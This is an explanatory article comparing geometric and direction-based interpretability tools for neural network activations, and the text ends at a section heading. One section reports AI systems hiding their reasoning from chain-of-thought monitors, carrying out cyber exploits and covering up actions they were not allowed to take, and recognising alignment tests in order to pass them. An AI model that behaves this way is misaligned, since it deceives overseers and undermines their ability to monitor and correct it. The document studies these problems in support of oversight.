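# Coordinate-free and direction-based tools for understanding neural network representations

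## What do the two families of tool look at?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers design the training procedure, but training sets the numbers that the network multiplies by, often billions of them, and looking at those numbers doesn't reveal what the network has learned. Interpretability research tries to find out, and much of it studies the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Coordinate-free tools, which some researchers call geometry-agnostic, summarise how the lists from many inputs lie relative to each other, without naming any axis. Direction-based tools, also called coordinate-based, find directions in the space that contains the lists, then read or change those directions.

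Both approaches are older than today's language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point to work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how a network can spread one concept over many units. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman studied the internal states of a small network that processed sentences word by word. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and then followed the path the state took through a sentence. His study used both approaches, since it picked out directions and then looked at the shape of that path.

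### From a sentence to a vector

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", which has five tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the standard account, in which the model also adds a vector for the token's place in the sentence. Many newer models bring in the position later.

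From here on, each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: at the word "is", it takes in the vectors of "is" and of every earlier token, and adds its result to the vector at "is". This is how something about "Germany" and "capital" can reach the end of the sentence. The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and adds its result in the same way. With x for the vector that enters a layer, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the two steps as:

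x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

These equations leave out the rescaling that real layers apply to the vector before each block uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps the simplified form because it makes clear that every block adds to one common vector, which is the most important fact for the tools. After ten layers, the vector at "is" therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of twenty blocks. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Berlin" scores highest if the model has learned the relevant fact.

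In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers, and there are 32 layers. A five-token sentence therefore produces 160 vectors, one per token at each layer, or about 655,000 numbers. An activation is the vector that one layer produces for one token (or, in other kinds of network, for one input). A representation is the whole set of activations at one layer, over some set of inputs. To keep the amount of data manageable, researchers often choose one layer and save only the activation at the last token, where attention can bring in information from the rest of the sentence.

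*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that activations hold rich information about what a model is computing but are opaque as raw numbers. Researchers can show that the information is there by swapping activations between two runs. They run the model on a sentence about France and store the activations, then run it on the same sentence with "Germany" in place of "France", pasting in the stored activations of one component. If the model then gives the answer for France, that component carries information on which the answer depends.

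### A cloud of points or a space of directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a position in a space with 4,096 axes, just as a list of two numbers is a position on a map. A thousand sentences give a thousand positions, which together form a point cloud. An invented example with two numbers per activation is enough to show what each family of tool does with a point cloud.

| Sentence | Activation |
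|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is" | (3, 1) |
| "The capital of France is" | (3, 2) |
| "Beat two eggs with" | (0, 5) |

Coordinate-free tools measure the distances between points. The two capital sentences are 1 apart, and the egg sentence is 5 from the Germany sentence and about 4.2 from the France sentence, so the cloud has a tight pair and an outlier. The distances don't show why the pair belongs together, but they would stay the same if someone rotated the whole cloud, a property called invariance.

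Direction-based tools start with a vector in the space, say (1, 0), and measure how far each activation extends along it. This measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The three sentences score 3, 3 and 0. Perhaps (1, 0) stands for "this text is about a country". If so, a researcher can use it to score a fourth sentence, or can add a multiple of it to the egg sentence's activation and see whether the model starts writing about countries. But three sentences are too few to settle what the direction stands for, and it might equally mean "this sentence begins with *The*". *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the features that researchers find in this way as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, which is also a good way to treat every direction in the later experiments.

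The usual reason for studying directions rather than the 4,096 individual numbers is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly describes concepts as smeared across many neurons. Directions are also practical because all layers add to the same vector, the residual stream. A researcher can therefore estimate a direction at one layer and look for it at others, although only a test can show whether it still represents the same concept there.

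### Six tools and what each returns

Three of the tools summarise point clouds. A similarity score, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for the same arrangement up to rotation and overall scale. Persistent homology, the main tool from topology, returns a barcode with one bar for each cluster or loop in a cloud, showing the distances at which it appears and vanishes. An estimate of intrinsic dimension gives the number of independent ways in which the points vary locally.

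The barcode for the three sentences above can be worked out by hand. At distance zero each point is its own cluster, so there are three bars. As the permitted distance grows, the two capital sentences join at 1 and one bar ends. The egg sentence joins them at about 4.2 and a second bar ends. The third bar never ends. A long bar means that a separation persists over a wide range of distances, and here the gap between 1 and 4.2 reflects how far the egg sentence is from the tight pair of capital sentences. A curled sheet of paper illustrates intrinsic dimension. It takes three coordinates to locate a point of the sheet in the room, but an ant on the paper can move in only two independent ways, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2.

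The other three tools work with directions. A linear probe is a classifier, or a regression for numerical properties, trained on labelled examples to read one property from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large list of directions called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change the model's behaviour.

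The probe has the simplest mathematics. In the form that *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses, training finds a vector w with as many entries as the activation x. The probe then computes

P(the property is present) = σ(w · x)

where w · x is the dot product and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. So the probe's direction is w, and its verdict depends only on how far the activation reaches along it. Researchers used probes to build up a rich catalogue of what is present in activations between 2016 and 2019, mostly facts about grammar. Barez and colleagues warn that one should think carefully about what such a result permits one to conclude. A property can be readable from an activation without the model making any use of it.

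The tools also differ in what a researcher needs before starting. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all need a dictionary or labelled examples, and they test the model's individual neurons as a substitute that needs neither. Coordinate-free tools need no labels, but they do need more than one activation, because a single activation has no distances, loops or dimension. A trained probe can classify one new input immediately, whereas a coordinate-free tool must compare the input with others or use activations from many of its tokens.

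### Why look inside at all?

Reading what a model writes takes less work than using either kind of tool. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. This works as long as the important reasoning is in the text.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the past year. The team's main aim used to be a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, part by part. It now puts more weight on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be doing more of their thinking internally, without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,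 and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve and use methods that inspect activations directly.

Lindsey's other main reason is that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written account may not be enough to determine that.

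None of this shows that the available tools are adequate. Barez and colleagues, who also argue that safety training and adversarial testing can miss a deceptive model, leave open whether current methods of examining a model's internals are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved in the same direction as Anthropic's a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main goal and proposed judging methods by how well they do on concrete tasks. By that standard, a comparison of two families of tool starts from the questions that a safety team needs to answer.

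### Six safety questions

- Is the model deceiving on this input? A monitor has to decide about one conversation at a time, preferably before anyone acts on the answer.
- Has someone manipulated the input? An attacker can word a request, or alter an image, so that the model does something its developers tried to prevent.
- What did training change? Developers who train a model further for one purpose want to know what else has shifted, including anything that their tests do not cover.
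- Are there problems that nobody listed? A probe for deception cannot find a fault that its makers never thought to label.
- What causes a behaviour, and can developers change it? If a model slips a security hole into monitoring code, it may be scheming or it may be confused, and the two call for very different responses.
- Does a finding carry over to another model? Many experiments use open-weight models, as Shone and Dunlap's do, while the models that raise the most concern are often closed and soon replaced.

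A single audit can encounter several of these. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of language models to translate its activations into text and back. The translations pointed to cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these with independent methods. The technique belongs to neither family as defined above, because it returns a description in words, but someone reading only the model's output would have missed what it found.

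Nanda and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers went beyond detection and changed a model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so 8% is not a clean measurement of how the model behaves when it believes it is not being tested, but the increase showed that the 0% result could not be trusted.

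## Which findings survive a change of coordinates?

The numbers in an activation depend partly on arbitrary choices. If one layer of a network doubled its outputs and the next layer halved them before using them, the activations between the two would double, but the network's answers would stay the same. A researcher who reported the length of those activations would partly be reporting the doubling. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that interpretability tools should not depend on any such change of coordinates, and asked what a tool that fully met this demand could still find.

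### Wentworth's argument

A network can store x′ = g(x) in place of a layer's activation x, for any reversible function g, and behave the same if the layers around it are adjusted. The previous layer applies g to its result, and the next layer, which originally computed f(x), undoes g first by computing f(g⁻¹(x′)). Wentworth lets g be any smooth reversible map, such as a rotation, a stretch or a switch to polar coordinates. Since none of these changes affects the network's behaviour, he wants a tool to assign the same meaning to the same structure under all of them.

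Very little survives a change of coordinates. Near any one activation, a smooth layer acts like a matrix, its Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each output per small change in each input. Changing the input and output coordinates multiplies the Jacobian by an invertible matrix on each side. A suitable choice of these matrices turns any Jacobian into a matrix with r ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Only r, the rank, is the same for every choice. It counts the independent ways a small change in input can alter the output. In Wentworth's example, a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, but the output depends on the input only through a summary of 22 numbers. The rank is then at most 22 in all coordinates, which a researcher can detect by computing the Jacobian at many activations.

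This argument is first-order, so it applies to the function itself only where the derivative's rank is constant nearby. For example, x² and x³ both have slope 0 at x = 0, but no change of coordinates can turn one into the other, because x² gives the same output for 0.1 and −0.1 and x³ doesn't.

Some properties of a function over the whole space also survive a change of coordinates. Wentworth starts with a function that sends the labels 1 to 5 to two outputs. If three labels go to one output and two to the other, no renaming can turn this into a four-one split. In a continuous space, these groups keep their shapes but not their sizes, because a smooth map can stretch a short interval over the whole number line. The inputs that a layer maps to zero might form a circle, a line, two circles or a knot, and no smooth reversible map of the space turns one of these into another. Properties of this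 kind are the subject of topology.

Sparsity does not survive an arbitrary change of coordinates. Many interpretability methods look for coordinates in which only a few entries matter at a time. But some change of coordinates turns any Jacobian of rank r into a matrix with r ones and zeros elsewhere, which is about as sparse as it can be. If every change of coordinates is allowed, finding sparse coordinates is therefore no evidence about the network. Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and the rest of topology for a small further part. He concluded that researchers need some reason to restrict which coordinate changes are allowed, and suggested looking for one in the data, the initial weights or the training process.

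In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher uses a reversible map to give a layer new coordinates, some of which are meant to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The map passes the test if copying those coordinates from one run into another changes the network's answer just as changing the variable would change the algorithm's. They proved that such a map exists for any network and any algorithm for the task, under fairly mild assumptions, such as that the layers lose no information about the input and that the network solves the task.

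The paper's experiments also included networks that can't do the task, which the theorem did not cover. In one task, the model has to name the recipient in a sentence where one person gives something to another. With a flexible map, Pythia language models with random, untrained weights matched a simple algorithm in 100% of test cases. Linear maps came close to that score only in the fully trained model. The test therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one only when the maps were restricted to linear ones.

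### Rotations, stretches and bends

Most tools depend on more structure than Wentworth's test permits, but they differ in how much. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the largest set of linear relabellings that leaves each unchanged. The table below follows the paper's ordering and adds barcodes, probe accuracy and a last row for bends. Rotations in the table include reflections, and every row also permits shifting the whole cloud. A measurement that survives the relabellings in one row also survives those in the rows above it.

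| Relabelling | What stays the same | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Distances | Length of a steering vector; reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder; length of a bar in a barcode |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Angles and ratios of distances | Linear CKA; cosine similarity of two directions; intrinsic dimension estimated from neighbour distances; ratio of a bar's end to its start |
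| Any invertible linear map | Straight lines and flat subspaces | Canonical correlation; accuracy of an unregularised probe; exact rank of the cloud |
| Any continuous reversible map | Connected pieces and loops | Topology of the underlying shape; for smooth maps, also the rank of the Jacobian |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), in the third row, is an older similarity score than CKA. It finds weighted sums of the numbers in one representation that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the numbers in the other. An invertible linear map changes the best weights but not the maximum correlation.

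The names "coordinate-free" and "direction-based" are misleading about which findings survive a change of coordinates. CKA, persistent homology and estimates of intrinsic dimension are coordinate-free only in the sense that their output contains no direction. In their standard forms, they start from distances or dot products between points, so stretching the space along one axis changes their results. A linear probe gives a direction, but its accuracy stays the same under any invertible linear map, provided that its training doesn't penalise large weights.

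A sparse autoencoder's findings only partly survive a change of coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that if h becomes Ah, multiplying the dictionary by A and the encoder by A's inverse keeps every feature's strength exactly the same on every input. But the reconstruction error is also multiplied by A, which preserves the length of every possible error only if A is a rotation. Stretching one axis tenfold multiplies squared errors along it by a hundred, so a new autoencoder trained on the stretched activations might use more of its dictionary for that axis.

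Bending a shape preserves its topology but usually changes the barcodes that persistent homology computes from it. The standard constructions take only the distances between points as input, as *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) explains, so any change of coordinates that preserves those distances also preserves the barcode. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (2018) states a stronger result, that a barcode survives any continuous reversible map if the function that determines when each part of the shape enters the calculation moves along with the shape. Bending a point cloud and then measuring new distances replaces that function, so the guarantee no longer applies.

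### How much invariance is desirable?

A tool lower in the table may not always be better. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) records a dispute about this. Some researchers want a similarity score to ignore every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo any such map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, argues that this requirement is too strong.

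Their first objection is that any score ignoring all invertible linear maps must give every representation the same value when each activation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs. In that case, such a map can turn almost any set of activations into almost any other. If two models with 4,096 numbers per activation were compared on a thousand sentences, canonical correlation would report a perfect match whatever the models had learned.

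The other objections concern training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Stretching the inputs therefore changes how a network learns, although rotating them has no effect in the simplest networks. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting weights had similar directions of largest variation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Scale therefore contains information that is consistent across training runs, and a score that ignores it would count a match in the directions of least variation as much as a match in the directions of most variation.

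A score that ignores rotations and separate rescalings of each axis also ignores every other invertible linear map, because any such map amounts to a rotation, then a rescaling of each axis, then another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues instead chose a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Their training argument is a good reason for that choice when we ask what a network learned. It is a weaker one when we ask what a finished network computes, because the next layer can give large weights to a direction along which activations vary little.

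### A stretched square

We can see the differences with just four points, the corners of a square at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If we multiply the second coordinate of each point by ten, the next layer can divide it by ten again, so a network could use either version.

| Measurement | Square | Stretched square |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation with the original | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA with the original | 1 | 0.714 |
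| Cosine similarity of (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | −0.98 |
| End-to-start ratio of the loop's bar | 1.41 | 1.005 |
| Dimensions in use (participation ratio) | 2 | 1.02 |
| Accuracy of a probe for left against right | 100% | 100% |

Linear CKA compares dot products between points. For a square and a copy stretched by a factor of s along the second axis, the score is (1 + s²) / √(2(1 + s⁴)), which is 0.714 when s = 10. As s grows, the second axis supplies nearly all of the copy's dot products, so the score approaches 0.707, the score for comparing the square with a line, and never falls below it.

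The two corners on the right, (1, 1) and (1, −1), start at a right angle from the centre, so their cosine is 0. The stretch moves them to (1, 10) and (1, −10), which have dot product 1 − 100 = −99 and squared length 101 each, so their cosine becomes −99/101, or about −0.98. A researcher who uses cosine similarity to compare meanings would call the two inputs unrelated before the stretch and near-opposites after it.

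In the square's barcode, the loop appears at distance 2, when all four sides have joined, and vanishes at 2.83, when the diagonals join. In the stretched version, the long sides join at 20 and the diagonals at 20.1, so the loop disappears almost as soon as it forms. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) recommends measuring a bar by the ratio of its end to its start rather than by its length, because uniform scaling doesn't change the ratio. Stretching the square along one axis still lowers the ratio from about 1.41 to 1.005, and nobody would take a ratio that small for a real loop in a noisy cloud.

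Some researchers choose a different distance to reduce this problem. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) notes that each layer stretches some regions and shrinks others, so it measures distance along a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. If k is 2 and each link counts as one step, the square and the stretched square give the same graph, four points in a ring, and the loop survives unchanged. But sliding the top edge of the square sideways by its own length makes one diagonal as short as a side, which adds a link across the middle of the graph and removes the loop. This slide is also an invertible linear map, so the graph distance protects the loop against only some of these maps.

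The participation ratio is a common measure of how many dimensions a cloud of points uses. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. The stretch changes the variances from 1 and 1 to 1 and 100, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.02, although the four points still span two dimensions.

The probe that separates left from right uses the first coordinate and works equally well before and after the stretch. No linear probe can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other in either case. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers often add to stop a probe from fitting noise, breaks this invariance. After the stretch, a probe that separates top from bottom needs only a tenth of its former weight, so the usual penalty on squared weights falls to a hundredth, and training will favour the second axis over others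 that are equally informative.

### Steering vectors and probes follow different rules

Suppose every activation h becomes Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. Adding a steering vector v to h gives A(h + v) = Ah + Av in the new coordinates, so the steering vector must become

v′ = Av

A probe computes w · h, and the new probe has to get the same number from Ah. This means w′ · Ah = w · h for every h, which requires

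w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

or, in words, the inverse transpose of A times w. Multiplying the two new vectors gives w′ · v′ = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w · v. The amount by which a steering vector shifts a probe's reading is therefore the same in all linear coordinates. The cosine between the two vectors is not, because it also divides by their lengths.

Suppose the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1) before the square is stretched. The steering vector becomes (1, 10) and the probe becomes (1, 0.1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.198 because the square is stretched more in one direction than the other. A rotation would keep the two vectors identical, since the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, and uniform scaling would change only their lengths.

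Many researchers nevertheless steer a model by adding its probe vector to the activations. In the original square, this pushes an activation by (1, 1). In the stretched square, it adds (1, 0.1), which is a push of (1, 0.01) in the old coordinates, almost entirely along the first axis. The same method therefore produces different interventions in two networks that behave identically. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that agrees with every invertible linear change of coordinates is the one that always returns zero. To get a nonzero steering vector from a probe, a researcher must therefore first decide how to measure lengths and angles.

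*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe directly to an activation a type mismatch, and instead measures changes to the activation by their effect on the model's output. The method applies to a language model's final activation, whose dot product with each token's vector determines that token's probability. Park and colleagues average the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities, add a multiple of the probe to this average, and look for the activation that would produce the new average. Token vectors and probes both enter through dot products with activations, so they transform in the same way and can be added in any linear coordinates. The paper proves that, of all activations with the desired probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method was tested on Gemma-3-4B,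 a small Google model, with a probe for third-person verb forms. It moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while adding the probe directly pushed probability towards the unrelated word "to" along the way.

Whether a direction survives a change of coordinates also depends on how it was found. A common steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Since the average of Ah is A times the average of h, this vector automatically follows the rule v′ = Av. Principal component analysis instead picks the direction of largest variance. The square has no such direction, but in the stretched version the second axis has 99% of the variance. Some direction-finding methods are fully invariant to linear maps. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes one, the interaction basis,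 which chooses directions by how adjacent layers interact. Its invariance doesn't make the directions meaningful, and the paper presents their interpretability as a conjecture.

### Relabelling trained networks

Cain (2026) carried out such relabellings on trained networks in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Gauge freedom is a term from physics for changes of description that make no physical difference. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix D, and multiplied the final classifier's weights by D⁻¹. The classifier's scores changed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error, and every prediction stayed the same. But the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average.

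Nearest neighbours changed too. Cain listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after, and measured the overlap as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. The average was 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share between eight and nine members, so about 16% of neighbours changed, not about 28% as Cain concludes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the effect depended on how unevenly D stretched the space. A pure rotation changed nothing, while a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour.

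Cain recommends either using measurements that don't change under linear maps or fixing the coordinates, for example by whitening, which rescales the cloud until it varies equally in all directions. Whitening turns the stretched square back into the original one, but it discards scale, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. In the digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, so whitening made a direction that barely varied count as much as the one that varied most. Cain also suggests that CKA tends to be more stable under linear maps. This is true for rotations but not for linear maps in general, as Kornblith and colleagues state and the score of 0.714 shows.

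These experiments used small networks in which a linear layer directly follows the activations. In a transformer's residual stream, the next weights can undo fewer changes of coordinates. Most current models apply RMSNorm to each block's input, dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves that size unchanged, so the next weights can undo it, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate a language model's residual stream without altering the output. An uneven stretch changes the size of different vectors by different factors, so no fixed adjustment of the next weights can undo it.

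The permitted relabellings also depend on the details of the normalization layer. After the division, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are and differ enough between coordinates, the only permitted rotations or reflections are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Merging the gains into the neighbouring weights, as *SliceGPT* does, permits all the others again. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which rules out flipping some signs and not others. Sweeney applied the permitted changes to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and no output score moved by more than about 0.0001. As a control, flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the scores by more than 100.

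Distance-based tools are less of a worry on the residual stream than the stretched square suggests, because CKA, cosine similarity and barcodes all survive the relabellings that *SliceGPT* and Sweeney describe. Lists of individual coordinates don't survive them. When Sweeney relabelled a model and its steering vectors together, the steering effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, but the ten most important coordinates afterwards included none of the original ten.

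There is more freedom to change coordinates inside the attention block. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token and uses only their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose, the same pair of rules as for steering vectors and probes, therefore leaves the output unchanged. Many recent models rotate queries and keys to mark positions, which limits the choice of matrix but still allows it to stretch some planes more than others. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model whose outputs are otherwise identical. As an alternative, they measure how much replacing one key with another would change the attention scores, on average over the queries, which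 does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

One reasonable objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances in that model are facts about it, whatever other versions might exist. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who generalises from such distances to show that they recur across training runs. The objection is sound for a monitor that only has to work on one deployed model, because that model's coordinates stay fixed. A claim about how language models in general represent honesty or refusal needs the evidence from multiple training runs.

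## Does a network have natural coordinates of its own?

Wentworth asked for a reason to allow some changes of coordinates and not others. The design of a transformer's MLP blocks provides one. Each block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, which gives one number for each hidden unit, or neuron. It then applies an activation function to each number separately, multiplies the results by a second matrix, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

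ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The rotation therefore changes what the network computes, even though it is reversed after the ReLU. Reordering neurons or multiplying one by a positive number doesn't have this effect, because the weight matrix after the ReLU can undo it. Researchers call axes that a network's design singles out in this way a privileged basis.

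Many current models, including Llama 3.1 8B, use a gated version. Each neuron computes two dot products with the incoming vector x, and its activation is

SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Flipping the signs of both w_in and the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream changes nothing. The sign of a gated neuron is therefore a convention, but its axis is not.

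The axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary, because no function acts on its coordinates one by one, apart from the gains in its normalization layers. In practice they are not entirely arbitrary, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales its updates separately for each coordinate, so it behaves differently after a rotation. However, it doesn't lead separate models to the same axes. McCann (2026) compared independently trained transformers, the largest with 70 million parameters, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation.

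### Concepts as directions

A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, but they may not. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction, which need not line up with a neuron. The network expresses the concept's strength by how far an activation extends along that direction, and combines concepts by addition.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrated the addition with an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the network's activations for pictures of an elephant and a pink ball, then subtracted its activation for a plain ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activation for a picture of a pink elephant. In ten further examples, adding the activations for two separate objects approximated the activation for both together significantly better than a baseline, while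 adding the pixels did not. These results support addition, but they would be much the same whether or not the direction for "pink" lined up with a single neuron.

Superposition is the stronger claim that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds the vectors of the concepts that are present, then reads each concept by taking the dot product of the sum with that concept's vector.

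| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A occurs alone, ReLU removes the two negative readings and the output is exactly right. When A and B occur together, the network still outputs both, but at half strength. When all three occur together, the outputs are all zero, just as when none occur. The scheme therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. If each of the three occurred independently in 1% of inputs, two or more would occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

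Larger spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in absolute value, so a network could store far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference between any two.

In the example, the first coordinate is positive for A and negative for B and C, so someone studying it as a neuron would find no single meaning. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron with several meanings isn't proof of superposition. Two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, yet each coordinate responds to both. A rotation is enough to separate them, whereas A, B and C overlap and need a dictionary with more entries than dimensions.

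Some of the evidence that concepts are easier to recognise along directions other than the coordinate axes comes from tests with people. In a word intrusion task, a person sees words that score highly on one coordinate, plus one word that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and others in which people succeeded 57% of the time with the raw coordinates of word vectors and 71% with sparse directions derived from them. We can infer little about MLP neurons from this result, because word vectors, like the residual stream, have no activation function that would privilege their axes.

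### Which linear coordinates?

Klindt and colleagues also draw on identifiability theory, which asks when a network must recover the variables that produced its data. Suppose hidden variables z, such as "elephant" and "pink", generate an image, and a network trained to classify images turns it into an activation y. If the combined map from z to y is reversible, and the task depends on every variable, then at the best possible solution

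y = Az

for some matrix A. The theory thus narrows the possible relabellings from every smooth bend to the linear ones. That is a large step towards what Wentworth asked for, but A remains unknown, so the result shows that concepts have directions without showing which directions they are.

Sparsity can help find natural coordinates once bends are ruled out. If two concepts rarely occur together, most activations lie close to one of two lines. With axes along those lines, most activations have one large coordinate, but they would usually have two if the axes were rotated by 45 degrees. Klindt and colleagues use this idea to recover the variables up to their order, even when there are more variables than dimensions. The argument needs the real variables to be sparse, because no linear map into fewer dimensions is reversible for every combination of concepts (see the third row of the table).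 It also assumes that the network has reached the best possible solution, which training doesn't guarantee.

Finding the directions still leaves open how to measure the angles between them. Park, with Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, proposed an answer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call two concepts causally separable if one can change without the other: "king" can become "queen" or "roi", so a word's gender and its language are separable. Their causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that makes such concepts perpendicular. They estimate it as

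⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between token vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors γ over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the token vectors have variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. Let the change from male to female be (2, 1) and the change from English to French be (2, −1). The ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a cosine of 0.6 and suggests that the concepts are related. The causal inner product divides the first term by 4, so it is 1 − 1 = 0.

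This inner product stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. Multiplying a probe by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also gives a vector that follows the transformation rule for steering. This is consistent with the proof by Yao and colleagues that no such conversion exists from the probe alone, since this one also uses the token vectors. The estimate assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, and its justification covers only the last layer, where the network multiplies activations by the token vectors.

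### The case for neurons

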